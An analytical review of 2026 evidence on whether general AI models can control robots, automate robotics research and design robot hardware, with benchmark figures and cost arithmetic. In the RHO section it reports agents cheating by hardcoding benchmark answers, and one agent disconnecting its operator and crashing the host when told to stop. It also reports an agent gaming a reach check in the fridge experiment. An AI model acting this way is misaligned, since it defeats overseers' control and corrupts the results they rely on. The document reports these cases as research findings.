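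Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages in the way. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts on a conveyor. However, across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models left only five dishes in the rack, and none of them ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Playing a melody demands reasoning and accurate pointing. General ability currently seems to help least with laundry, which changes shape whenever the robot touches it, although the T-shirt in XDOF's test shows that handling cloth isn't impossible.

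*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, combines results from many benchmarks into a Robot Intelligence Index. If one system leads another by d points, its odds of scoring higher on the same benchmark are 10^(d/400) to 1, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The company compares each new leader with π0, the best robot policy in the index in October 2024. For two years, the leader's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months. Since September 2026, they have doubled about every five weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's odds are now about 100 to 1.

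A model's odds of winning can rise quickly while its absolute performance stays low, because a system that finishes a tenth of its tasks will nearly always beat one that finishes none. On the hardest tasks of a RoboDojo test with physical robots, the top general-purpose model fully completes about one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees. Other measures in the index are more encouraging. Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025 and tracks the share of their tasks that the leading policy can do in at least four out of five attempts. That share grew from 17% to 25% over one year, then to 43% in the next three months.

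Playground calculates that after another year at the pace since September, the top system would complete about nine in ten of those hardest tasks, compared with about a quarter if progress returned to its two-year average. The faster projection is much less certain than the measurements behind it, because it extends a trend that has lasted less than three months and depends heavily on two models released within eight days of each other.

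### Whether the gains came from general ability

These results support the claim that human-level AI would quickly solve robotics more strongly if the models became good at controlling robots as a by-product of becoming more capable in general. This is the most likely explanation for the earlier gains. When Anthropic repeated Project Fetch in June 2026, it said it had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. OpenAI gives a similar account of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company's researchers began the year expecting to build robot control on video-generating models such as Sora, but changed their minds after finding that their general models could be applied to robots directly.

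The newest models may be better at controlling robots than their coding ability would suggest. Most general-purpose models control robots partly by writing code, so Playground checked whether their robot ratings follow their coding ability. Across 21 models they mostly do, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). The company then fitted a trend to the 13 models released before October and compared the newer ones with it. GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above the rating its coding scores predicted, so its odds of winning were about nine times as high as expected. Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above, or about three times the expected odds. These gaps hardly changed when Playground also accounted for scores on a general intelligence index.

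Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, average coding rank rose by 20 percentile points, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. The robot rating rose by 317 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while average coding rank rose by 7 percentile points. Playground believes some laboratories have started training their models specifically for robots, but acknowledges that public results can't establish the cause.

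Another possible explanation is that models became better at judging positions in space, which Wu and colleagues found to be closely tied to success. Neither coding tests nor the intelligence index directly measures this skill. A model could improve at it by practising 3D design or clicking on small buttons, and so get better at robotics without any training on robots. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has headings on professional work, computer use, coding style and cybersecurity but none on robotics. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, since a company need not announce what it trains on.

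The reorganisation at OpenAI makes robot-specific training more plausible from now on. The company disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group, so people who know how to train robots now work with those who train the general models. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao he would read the move as a sign that OpenAI regards robotics as "no longer a special problem". OpenAI may also have wanted to save money, because it was under pressure to reduce its losses and had already dropped Sora.

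The laboratories could settle the question most simply by disclosing whether they trained these models on robot recordings or in robot simulators. A laboratory could also train two copies of a model, identical except that only one learns from such material, and compare them. Outsiders could test the models on unusual machines, with new tasks and an unfamiliar way of giving commands. If the advantage over the coding trend disappeared in these tests, training on familiar robots would be the more likely cause. If it remained, and models with better spatial judgement gained most whether or not they wrote better code, general ability would be the better explanation.

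Evidence of robot-specific training would not refute the claim. It would mean that a general model can become much better at controlling robots soon after its developers decide to try, which is encouraging for anyone who expects AGI to do physical work. But the improvement would then depend partly on robot data and on developers' choices about what to train, so it would not follow automatically from better reasoning.

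### Speed, cost and size

Roboticists disagree about whether models like these will ever run robots outside a laboratory. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could quite possibly do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doesn't expect that to happen, because GPT-6 Astra is slow, reacts badly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot. Even a robot that used it over the internet would probably need a smaller model for when the connection failed.

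The delays are long. In RoboMME, each decision took 18 seconds on average. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra took between about 8 and 28 minutes per episode, depending on the benchmark, roughly ten times as long as a family of VLAs. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese survey of the industry's reaction, reports an extreme case in which putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. It also notes that a machine on a BMW production line has to load a part every 37 seconds, which would leave time for about two decisions.

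Delays are only an inconvenience when a robot is handling an object that stays still, but a walking robot falls over if nothing corrects its balance. 机器之心 describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra control a four-legged robot's gait at 50 commands a second. The attempt lasted only five seconds because the model could not keep up. This favours the arrangement Binder suggested, in which a large model makes the slower decisions and a small network handles balance and reflexes.

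Costs vary even more than delays. An episode of RoboMME cost about $0.39 in model fees, so easy tasks can already be cheap. For the hardest physical tasks, Playground's figure of $115 includes the failed attempts:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

At a success rate of one in ten, each attempt costs about $11.50 and lasts about three minutes. At a 90% success rate, a completed task would cost about $13, close to the $12 in Playground's projection. But $11.50 for three minutes is $230 an hour, compared with the $30 an hour that Binder used for a human worker. Better reliability alone can't close that gap. The model would also have to reason less, or the price of running it would have to fall by a factor of about eight, even before counting the cost of the robot.

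Large price cuts are common in AI, and early VLAs were slow too. The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second, yet VLAs became a standard way to control robots. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said in October that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough. He thinks GPT-7 might solve robot intelligence outright next year. He has a commercial interest in this, since cheap general-purpose control would make Unitree's robot bodies more useful.

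Factories may be slower to change. In *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, O’Shei (2026) reports the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake's point that companies already working in factories collect data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce. O’Shei adds that running a model in a distant data centre creates connection risks that industry won't accept. He expects such models to plan the work while software on the machine controls its movements and keeps it safe.

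Several teams have tried to combine the two kinds of model, with mixed results so far. On EBench, letting GPT-6 Astra call on a trained policy raised its success rate from 46.7% to 56.0% and more than halved the token cost of each success. Yao and colleagues found that the model often called on the policy even for tasks the policy could rarely do, and that it sometimes dropped objects when it took back control. In tests by Wu and colleagues, letting GPT-6 Astra hand the arm over to a VLA cut the average time per attempt from 10.5 to 4.4 minutes, but success fell from 90% to 58%. When GPT-6 Astra instead corrected each of the VLA's proposed movements, success rose to 97%, but an attempt took almost 15 minutes.

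## Experiments with AI agents that do robotics research on real machines

General-purpose models have become much better at operating robots, but the claim that human-level AI would quickly solve robotics is mainly about AI doing robotics research. In 2026 several groups gave this research to coding agents, language models that can write, run and debug programs for hours. An agent hypothesizes why a robot fails, changes the control or training code, runs the robot, reads the logs and tries again.

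Eureka had already automated a similar loop for writing reward functions, but only in simulation, where a computer can undo a failed attempt instantly. With a physical robot, someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, judge whether the attempt worked, and stop untested code from damaging the arm.

### ENPIRE

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) describes one of the most complete attempts to have AI run this loop on real machines. In June 2026, the team from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley ran eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent.

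To prepare each task, people limited where the robot arms could go and recorded a few minutes of successes and failures. The agent then wrote a program to tell the two apart. For inserting a pin, the program combined a camera view of the pin's tip, the height of the gripper and an estimate of force. For a zip tie, it counted a success only when two cameras both showed the strap passing through the head.

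The agent also wrote a program to reset the scene. In pin insertion, this program picked up a pin and held it above the hole, so every attempt began just before the difficult part. This allowed more practice at insertion, but the trained policy didn't have to find or grasp the pin.

After that, the agents worked alone. They could search the internet, read papers and rewrite the training code without asking permission, but they couldn't alter the resets or the success checks. They could use hand-written rules, imitation, reinforcement learning or a mixture. The main tasks were putting pins into holes 4 mm wide, seating a graphics processor in its slot, cutting the tail off a zip tie, and Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position without gripping it.

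The resulting policies reached a 99% success rate, but this figure allows the robot eight tries at a task. If the tries were independent and each succeeded with probability p, then

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.99, which gives p ≈ 0.44.

A policy that failed more than half of its individual tries could therefore score 99% if the tries were independent. They weren't, because the robot could see what had gone wrong and adjust. Xiao and colleagues count this kind of recovery as part of the skill. That is reasonable for a pin, which the robot can lift and try again, but extra tries don't help when a failure can't be undone, such as when the robot drops a plate and it breaks.

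The researchers compared three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three solved Push-T in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. Two of the three failed on the real robot. It is harder to tell whether a change to the code helps on a real table than in a simulator, because friction and the arm's behaviour vary from one trial to the next, so an agent can easily mistake luck for progress.

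A chart on the web page for NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* shows 86 ideas that a team of agents tried for pin insertion over about three hours. A few ideas account for most of the improvement. The best one, which kept the policy close to its demonstrations while it learned by trial and error, added 10.8 percentage points to the team's average success rate. Changing the batch size (the number of examples the network learns from at once) added 0.9 points. Both are standard techniques, and the agents started with a training pipeline from the researchers' earlier work, so they were mostly selecting and tuning known methods.

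In another version of the chart, a step labelled "Re-evaluate" adds 12.5 points, more than any of the labelled ideas. The label suggests that this gain came from measuring the policies again rather than from changing the method.

Jim Fan, who co-leads the NVIDIA group involved, called the project the first "AutoResearch in the physical world", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help*. *Nvidia's ENPIRE Lets Coding Agents Train Robots Overnight* quotes him as saying that part of the laboratory "now self-improves tirelessly overnight" and that staff read the reports in the morning. But the paper thanks five people for "fleet operation", so the robots evidently still needed some human attention.

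### The return on adding robots

If AI researchers are cheap to copy, the speed of robotics research will depend heavily on how much faster they make progress when more of them work in parallel, each with its own robot. Xiao and colleagues measured this speedup by giving the same task to teams of one, four and eight agents.

| | Push-T | Pin insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Time with one robot | about 5 hours | over 1.5 hours |
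| Time with eight robots | about 2 hours | about 40 minutes |
| Speed-up | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 | 90 ÷ 40 ≈ 2.25 |
| Speed-up per added robot | (2.5 − 1) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.21 | (2.25 − 1) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.18 |
| Robot-hours with one robot and with eight | 5 and 16 | 1.5 and 5.3 |

Each added robot contributed only about a fifth as much speed as the first. One reason is that agents in larger teams spent more time reading one another's results and less time running experiments, so each robot was idle more of the time. Token use per minute rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then jumped at eight. The total tokens needed to get a working policy rose much faster than the time fell.

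These two times for each task aren't enough to predict how fast the research would go with hundreds of robots. If every doubling of the fleet keeps multiplying the speed by the same factor, which for Push-T is 2.5^(1/3) ≈ 1.36, then making the research ten times as fast as with one robot would take about 190 robots. But if part of the work can't be divided, so that the time with N robots is a + b/N, then the Push-T results give a ≈ 1.6 hours and b ≈ 3.4 hours, and no number of robots could make the research more than about 3.2 times as fast.

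Both calculations concern a single small problem. Robotics has plenty of unrelated problems, and eight agents working on eight of them would have less need to read each other's work. Faster models would also help, because even a single robot was idle while its agent read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model. An AI that thought ten times as fast would remove most of this waiting, but it wouldn't shorten the time the arm spends moving.

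### Experimenting in simulation first

Agents can also save robot time by running most of their experiments in simulation. In *SimEX*, a September 2026 paper by Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues from Amazon's robotics researchers and two universities, an agent built a rough simulation of the robot's workspace from a photograph and a description. The work then had two stages.

In the simulation stage, the agent invented tasks to find weaknesses in its control software, picked one and fixed it. It then checked that it could still do the tasks it had solved earlier. Four copies of this process ran in parallel for 20 rounds each.

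The agent then got five trials on the real robot, about ten minutes in all. After each trial, it replayed the same program in the simulator and corrected the simulator if the simulated robot behaved differently from the real one. It wrote four possible repairs, tested them in simulation, and chose which, if any, to use in the next real trial.

On physical robots, the finished software put four plates into a tote in 10 of 10 trials, folded a towel in half in 8 of 10, and scanned and stowed two objects in 8 of 10. No competing method succeeded in more than 3 of the 30 trials. One of those methods was a version of ENPIRE that Hu and colleagues had rebuilt and given only five practice trials, whereas the original ran for hours. The comparison shows that simulation helps a lot when robot time is scarce, but it doesn't test whether SimEX would still win if both had a whole day on the robot.

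The simulator didn't have to be accurate. The towel model was coarse. In separate tests, where another simulator stood in for the real robot, the software at first almost always failed at barcode scanning, but it improved sharply after one trial and one repair. Average success at barcode scanning was 85% when the agent could test its repairs in simulation and 58% when it couldn't.

SimEX therefore weakens the objection that robotics research has to wait for physical trials. The agent replaced much of the robot time with thinking, which we would expect AI to make cheaper. For barcode scanning, each of four parallel processes used 5.4 hours of model time before the robot moved. A person still had to reset the scene between real trials.

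Two other systems have so far worked only in simulation. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), Claude Code rewrote a simulated robot's entire control program between trials, using pictures and logs of what had gone wrong. The robot could lift a cube after three rewrites and put a can in a bin after two. It then succeeded in every repeat trial, though there were only four for the cube.

The agent took 20 versions to reach a 91% success rate at stacking one cube on another. It traced errors of 5 to 8 cm partly to a wrong sign in the formula that converts camera pixels into positions. It also worked out that the other 9% of attempts failed because the gripper's fingers knocked the lower cube. But it never found a way to put the upper cube down without the fingers touching the lower one, although Kumar thinks there probably is one.

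*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) searched more widely. Its system keeps a collection of robot programs, each made up of several files. A coding agent revises one of them and tests it in a simulator. The system keeps any program that is the best at some task, even if it is poor at others, because a program that looks unpromising may lead to a good one several revisions later.

RHO's best program succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70.0%) on seven simulated tasks, about the same as the CaP-X system (68.3%), which had to call a language model repeatedly during each attempt. RHO's program was much better than CaP-X at handing an object from one arm to the other but worse at restacking cubes, and it succeeded at nut assembly in only 1 of 100 trials.

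The search cost $2,821 in model calls over 200 rounds. A single session with the same model cost $3.19 and reached 30%. Much of the improvement came from repeated attempts, which an AI can make in almost any number.

The agents also tried to cheat by looking for the benchmark's answers. In one early run, an agent was told to stop writing solutions for particular trials into the code. It then disconnected the operator and crashed the host computer by flooding it with processes. Elmaaroufi and colleagues decided that written instructions could not contain such an agent, so they isolated it from the scoring software.

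Better general models tend to do better research in these systems. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised SimEX's average in simulated barcode scanning from 67% to 82%. In Kumar's tests, Codex with the older GPT-5.3 couldn't do any of the three tasks. This is what we would expect if the claim were true. But the software around the model also matters. On an easier version of Push-T, Xiao and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 worked less efficiently in OpenAI's Codex software than in Anthropic's own.

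### Practising until it works

A rising success rate doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything, because more attempts also mean more chances to be lucky. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an October study from Luma AI, tested five models on 330 simulated tasks. It also tested three models, including one of those five, on five physical tasks. The study is the closest thing to an independent check of ENPIRE, though it is not an exact replication.

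To separate learning from luck, SEAR compared one long session with three fresh attempts, each a third as long. The long session helped most when a model took a long time to first succeed. GPT-5.6 usually succeeded quickly, and on the hardest set of simulated tasks it did slightly better with three short attempts.

Agents could also save useful code and notes for later tasks. This raised scores by about 8 to 10 percentage points, after allowing for normal variation between runs. Material saved by one model could also help another. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 scored 46.9% without any saved material, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with material saved by Opus 5.

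But agents saved mistakes too. In one run, Opus 5 wrote a faulty program to check whether it had placed an object correctly. The program reported 699 successes, of which 91% were false. The agent had recorded the program's results as fact, so every later session relied on them. The run's final score was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two otherwise identical runs.

On the physical robot, agents practised each task for up to 12 hours and had to learn to reset the scene themselves. Practice normally ended after ten successes in a row. People then set up ten new scenes for each task and ran the finished program once on each.

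| Agent | Average score of its finished programs on five physical tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.6% |

Six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the six programs then succeeded on all ten new scenes, and two succeeded on four. The agents had been practising on scenes that were too easy. In Push-T, only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice attempts started with the block more than 90 degrees from its target, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. An automatic reset saves human labour but determines which scenes the robot practises on, so a high practice score can overstate how well the robot would do in a room someone else has arranged.

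Wang and colleagues found that in 87 of the 116 attempts that failed or only partly succeeded, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or motion the agent had chosen for itself, typically after one mishap during practice. For instance, Fable 5.1 decided that its arm could reach only 49 cm, although it could have reached 56 cm by tilting the gripper. A human researcher can make the same error, but would probably get suspicious when a letter lay just out of reach.

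Fable 5.1 also learned to type digits on a number pad with a 22-joint robot hand in two and a half hours. It typed the first 100 digits of π three times, at about five keys a second, with one wrong digit in total. The hand is much more human-like than a gripper, and the agent learned entirely on the physical machine. But typing is unusually well suited to automated research because the keypad reports each keypress and nobody has to put anything back afterwards.

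### Resets, research questions and lasting skills

These experiments mostly used short tasks, and research on longer ones can stall. In *SEAR*'s successful cases, an agent could work on the whole skill at once. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, gave agents a simulated kitchen task with about 15 steps. The task was to move anything already on the top shelf of a fridge, then put mustard and mayonnaise there. The agents worked through 123 rounds over several weeks and never completed it.

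Suppose each of the 15 steps works 80% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5% of the time. Making the tenth step perfect raises this only to 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%, and only 0.8⁹ ≈ 13% of attempts reach the tenth step. An agent therefore learns very little about the later steps, and improvements to them are hard to detect. In the fridge experiment, almost all the accepted changes concerned perception, which the robot needed from the first step.

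People weren't allowed to write any robot code, but they made 113 repairs to the system that tested the agents' work and told the agents what had failed. They made about two repairs for each change the system accepted. Before one repair, the system judged whether the arm could reach an object by drawing a sphere around the arm's base. The agent learned to park the robot so that the object was exactly on the sphere's surface, where the arm often couldn't grasp it.

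The agents also kept working on a poor approach. Their image-recognition software could find shelves but couldn't identify the top one, so they wrote about three thousand lines of geometric rules to make up for it. A small vision-language model could identify the top shelf in all four pictures Wang tried, but the agents looked for one only after a person suggested it. He blames the system more than the agents, since it was set up to have them fix failing components but gave them no way to decide that a component was the wrong kind.

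Choosing better questions is a large part of research, and there is little evidence on whether agents can do it in robotics. People selected the main tasks in all these studies, though SimEX's agent chose its own practice problems, which is a modest version of the same skill.

Evidence from AI research without robots is discouraging, at least for the models of mid-2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents could do the engineering without help and propose hypotheses that experts found interesting. But the agents struggled to change direction when experiments refuted those hypotheses, and they lacked judgement about what would make a compelling result. An AI that matched the best human researchers would by definition not have these weaknesses.

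None of the experiments lasted long enough to test whether a skill keeps working for months, and Moravec's standard is six months without trouble. The agents in ENPIRE aimed for only 50 successes in a row on pin insertion, which a policy with a true success rate of 94% would manage about 5% of the time.

The robot also changes with use. During practice in SEAR, the robot wore through its gripper pads. In SEAR's simulated tests of hardware faults, programs written by Opus 5 still succeeded about 90% of the time when the fault left the main camera in place, but only 9% of the time when the camera had moved. A VLA that the same agent had trained succeeded 69% of the time with a moved camera. An agent that was still running might notice the problem and recalibrate the camera, but most of these systems save time and money by not running the agent once the program is finished.

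## Evidence on AI-designed robot hardware and the speed of physical testing

An AI agent can rewrite a control program in minutes, but someone has to build a new robot finger before anyone can test it. This delay hardly matters if today's robot bodies are good enough, because an AGI could operate them as they are. If they aren't, how quickly an AGI could invent better ones depends on how many times engineers have to build, test and redesign the hardware.

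### How far robot hands fall short

The gap between human and robot hardware is easiest to measure in hands. Inference Magazine quotes figures from the newsletter Construction Physics. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2, a design from around 2010, could carry 9 kg, and the five-fingered hand from the British company Shadow Robot carries 4 kg. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 180 times as many as the 94 touch sensors on a hand from Unitree. Another robot hand in the comparison has 17. Counting sensors is crude, since one electronic sensor may measure force more precisely than one nerve ending, but a 180-fold difference is still large.

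Robot fingers also wear out. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial work. Most robot hands still have two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Improving one property of a hand tends to make another worse. According to TechSpot, Alberto Rodriguez, who works on humanoids at Boston Dynamics, said his team has to trade strength and durability against dexterity and slimness.

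### Whether dexterity depends on touch

Brooks thinks touch is the main thing missing. In his 2025 essay, he describes companies that hope to teach humanoids dexterity by training networks on video of people's hands, much as networks learned to transcribe speech and label photographs. He replies that those successes depended on engineers first putting the raw signal into a suitable form, which they could do because people had spent decades working out how to record and transmit sounds and pictures for other people. Touch has no such tradition, and nobody can record everything a fingertip feels and play it back elsewhere. Training on video therefore captures the hands' movements but not the sensations that guide them. Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

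He illustrates this with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it round, and takes four times as long.

But she does light the match, and Binder uses similar evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. People with numb fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, yet they can still lift a brimming glass without spilling it, and people whose hands are permanently numb learn to guide them by eye. Some amputees weld with split hooks. To Binder, these cases suggest that a clever controller can do most tasks with poor hands, if slowly. A machine also doesn't need to grip a hammer, because its makers can bolt the tool to its arm, and the designers of a new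 factory can choose connectors that line themselves up. He concedes that the main exception is work done by feel.

None of these people lacks touch altogether. As Brooks notes, the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. Tests on robots are more direct evidence, and they suggest that touch helps a great deal but isn't always necessary. *House of Dextra* (Fay, Djapri and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-fingered hand that could turn 15 of 17 unfamiliar objects without a camera or touch sensors, using only the positions of its own motors. But GPT-6 Astra did much better on contact tasks once Zhou and colleagues gave it force readings. That result also suggests that a general model can make some use of touch readings without a very large dataset of recorded touch.

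Brooks and Binder are partly answering different questions. Brooks is judging humanoids meant to take over human jobs without any changes to those jobs, while Binder asks whether machines could run an industrial economy that people had rearranged to suit the machines. Pras Velagapudi, the technology chief of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says in Deccan Herald that general-purpose robots don't need human-level dexterity to be valuable. Brooks also expects useful robots with wheels and several arms.

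Rearranging work to suit robots is much harder in a home or a hospital ward, where the robot has to adapt to the patient. In *Robotic Dexterity*, Read (2024) rates personal care as exceptionally challenging, even for robots that only assist a human carer. Her paper is the plan for a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. She argues that better AI will do little for dexterity unless hardware also improves.

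She also warns that a successful teleoperated demonstration does not prove that a robot's body is suitable, because the human brain is so good at working around bad hardware. This is a strong point about ordinary robot software, but it is weaker against the claim that AGI would solve robotics, because an AI that learned physical skills as well as people do could work around bad hardware too. It would still need a lot of computing power, which is a large part of Read's complaint.

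### Bodies that AI has designed

Automatic design of robots is much older than language models. In *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms* (2000), Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved small crawling machines in a simulator from bars, motors and artificial neurons. A 3D printer made the bodies of the best ones, and people fitted the motors. In *Efficient Automatic Design of Robots* (2023), David Matthews and colleagues cut the time needed to find a design from days on a supercomputer to seconds on an ordinary computer. Their program started with a random legless shape and produced a design with legs, and the robot they built from it could walk. The machines in both papers could do little besides move across a surface.

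Also in 2023, Francesco Stella, Cosimo Della Santina and Josie Hughes used ChatGPT to help design a tomato-picking gripper. ChatGPT suggested what to build and roughly how to build it. The researchers then finished the design, made the gripper and tested it.

More recent systems design hands for particular tasks. *Lang2Morph* (2025) turns a written description of a task into settings for an adjustable hand, which a 3D printer can make in one piece. Its developers printed several hands and found that they were good at different things.

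*House of Dextra* searched for robot hand designs without using a language model. People designed a kit of motors, finger segments and fingertips, and wrote rules for combining them. Fay and colleagues trained one control policy on thousands of random hands so they didn't have to train a new one for each design. The program then tried 2,000 designs in simulation. The researchers printed and assembled four hands, including a human-like one for comparison. The human-like hand managed only 3 of the 17 objects used to test the best three-fingered hand, so copying the human hand may not be the best way to match what it does. But the winning hand was specialised for turning objects. The searches for grasping and flipping favoured other shapes, and were done only in simulation.

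By 2026 coding agents could do much more of the engineering. In *Task2Hand* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an agent produced 74 candidate hands for rotating objects, writing the models, tests and training code. People specified what the hand should do and chose a direction when the evidence was unclear or progress stopped. In simulation, the final four-fingered hand successfully rotated a cylinder in 70.8% of trials, compared with 51.6% for LEAP, an existing research hand. With a six-sided block, the figures were 45.6% and 37.3%. The researchers also made a physical prototype, but these scores don't measure its performance. The new hand's advantage in simulation is unsurprising, since it was designed for rotation and LEAP is a general-purpose hand.

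The agent needed a fixed set of tests to keep its revisions from making its designs worse. After further revisions with those tests in place, a hand still caught the object in 164 of 165 trials. Without the tests, the number fell to 14.

In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) asked four AI models to design a small gorilla robot. Each model received a picture, a list of tasks, data on available motors and examples of how to assemble them. The researchers then checked each design on a computer for problems such as colliding parts, missing screw holes and overloaded motors.

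| Model | Manufacture and assembly | Strength and motors | Movement | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 7 | 15 of 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4 of 10 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 6 of 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 5 of 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 23 |

Each model produced only one design, so the small differences in the lower rows mean nothing. But GPT-6 Astra's lead is large, which suggests that mechanical design is improving along with general ability, as the claim predicts. People corrected the remaining faults in GPT-6 Astra's gorilla, printed it in plastic and assembled it with eight off-the-shelf motors. The robot walked and waved using policies that an agent had trained in simulation. GPT-6 Astra also designed an ostrich with 15 motors, which was only simulated.

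An AI system has now done most of the design work for a robot that has been built, which was not the case with the tomato gripper three years earlier. The new robot is a walking toy, though, and is far less capable than a hand that could rewire a house.

### New materials and moving parts

The printed hands and the gorilla used off-the-shelf motors, which may be part of the problem. techUK's *Robot Actuators* (2025) explains that electric motors are most efficient when they spin fast with little turning force, but robots often have to lift things slowly. Engineers therefore add gears, which make the joint heavier and more expensive. Gears also make the joint hard to push backwards, so a geared finger doesn't give way easily when it hits something.

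ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* programme, which has £94 million and 26 teams, is funding alternative actuators. The company Sangtera is developing one that uses surface tension and is meant to fit inside a finger joint without gears. Other teams are making artificial muscles from rubbery films or fibres that change shape under a voltage. According to techUK, the film versions need high voltages, aren't reliable enough and are difficult to manufacture. Another project tried to give air-powered muscles precise control at low speed, which existing ones lack. ARIA now lists it as closed, without giving a reason.

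Several more teams are working on artificial skin. One has a material whose conductivity changes with the force on it, and plans to combine the material with strain and temperature sensors. Another measures changes in magnetic fields.

An AI could help with all of this by proposing materials, laying out sensors and predicting how a muscle will move. But a simulator can only calculate how a new film behaves if somebody has measured its stiffness, its friction and how it ages. A tiny production flaw may determine where the film tears, and tests on a handmade laboratory sample reveal little about mass-produced film. Inference Magazine gives the example of a touch-sensitive skin. Software could find a good arrangement for the sensors, but simulation would be a poor substitute for testing whether the skin survives a month of heavy use.

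Friction is hard to predict even with familiar materials. Whether a screw slips between two fingertips depends on a contact patch a few millimetres wide, which may be dusty, damp or worn smooth. The hands in *House of Dextra* worked despite this because their policy was trained with many values of friction. Such training works if the real value is within the range, but it can't be used to predict when a fingertip will wear through.

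### The arithmetic of building and testing

A simple formula helps to show how much a faster designer can save:

T = N × (d/s + p)

T is the total time, N is the number of design cycles, d is the time people take to design each version, s is how many times faster the AI designs it, and p is the time needed to make and test a prototype.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new hand takes 10 cycles, each with eight weeks of design and four weeks of making and testing.

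| Situation | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People design every version | 10 × (8 + 4) | 120 weeks |
| AI designs 10 times as fast | 10 × (0.8 + 4) | 48 weeks |
| AI designs 100 times as fast | 10 × (0.08 + 4) | 40.8 weeks |
| Design takes no time | 10 × (0 + 4) | 40 weeks |
| Design takes no time and 5 cycles are enough | 5 × (0 + 4) | 20 weeks |

As s grows, T approaches N × p, so faster design alone can speed up the work by at most a factor of (d + p)/p, which here is 12/4 = 3. Increasing design speed from 10 to 100 times human speed saves only about seven weeks. Halving the number of cycles after that saves 20 weeks.

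*House of Dextra* gives real figures for one cycle. The search took 6.48 hours, printing 12, assembly 0.8 and transferring the policy to the physical hand 2. So p = 12 + 0.8 + 2 = 14.8 hours, and the whole cycle takes about 21.3. An instant search would make the cycle only 1.4 times as fast. Splitting the printing equally between four printers would save more time by cutting p to 3 + 0.8 + 2 = 5.8 hours.

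Building several prototypes at once can also reduce N. If engineers in the invented example made five different hands per cycle and so needed four cycles, the total would fall to 4 × 4 = 16 weeks, but they would have to make 20 hands instead of 10. The saving is smaller when each design depends on what went wrong with the last one. In ENPIRE, eight robots were only about 2.5 times as fast as one.

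Endurance tests are harder to shorten. Brooks wants a robot hand to last for millions of cycles. At one grip every two seconds, three million grips take about ten weeks. Testing a hundred hands at once would give better statistics but wouldn't shorten the test. Engineers can speed up wear with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but this may cause failures that normal use wouldn't.

They can at least save the long test for the end. With instant design, the example would then take 40 + 10 = 50 weeks. Each time the hand failed the endurance test, a new prototype would add four weeks and a repeat test another ten, so two failures would bring the total to 78 weeks, or about a year and a half. That is far slower than software development, but still well within "a few years".

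### How many cycles an AI would need

On an optimistic view, simulation can replace most prototypes. Fay and colleagues tested 2,000 designs in simulation and built four hands, whose performance ranked in the order the simulation had predicted. An AI could run far larger searches and decide more carefully what to build.

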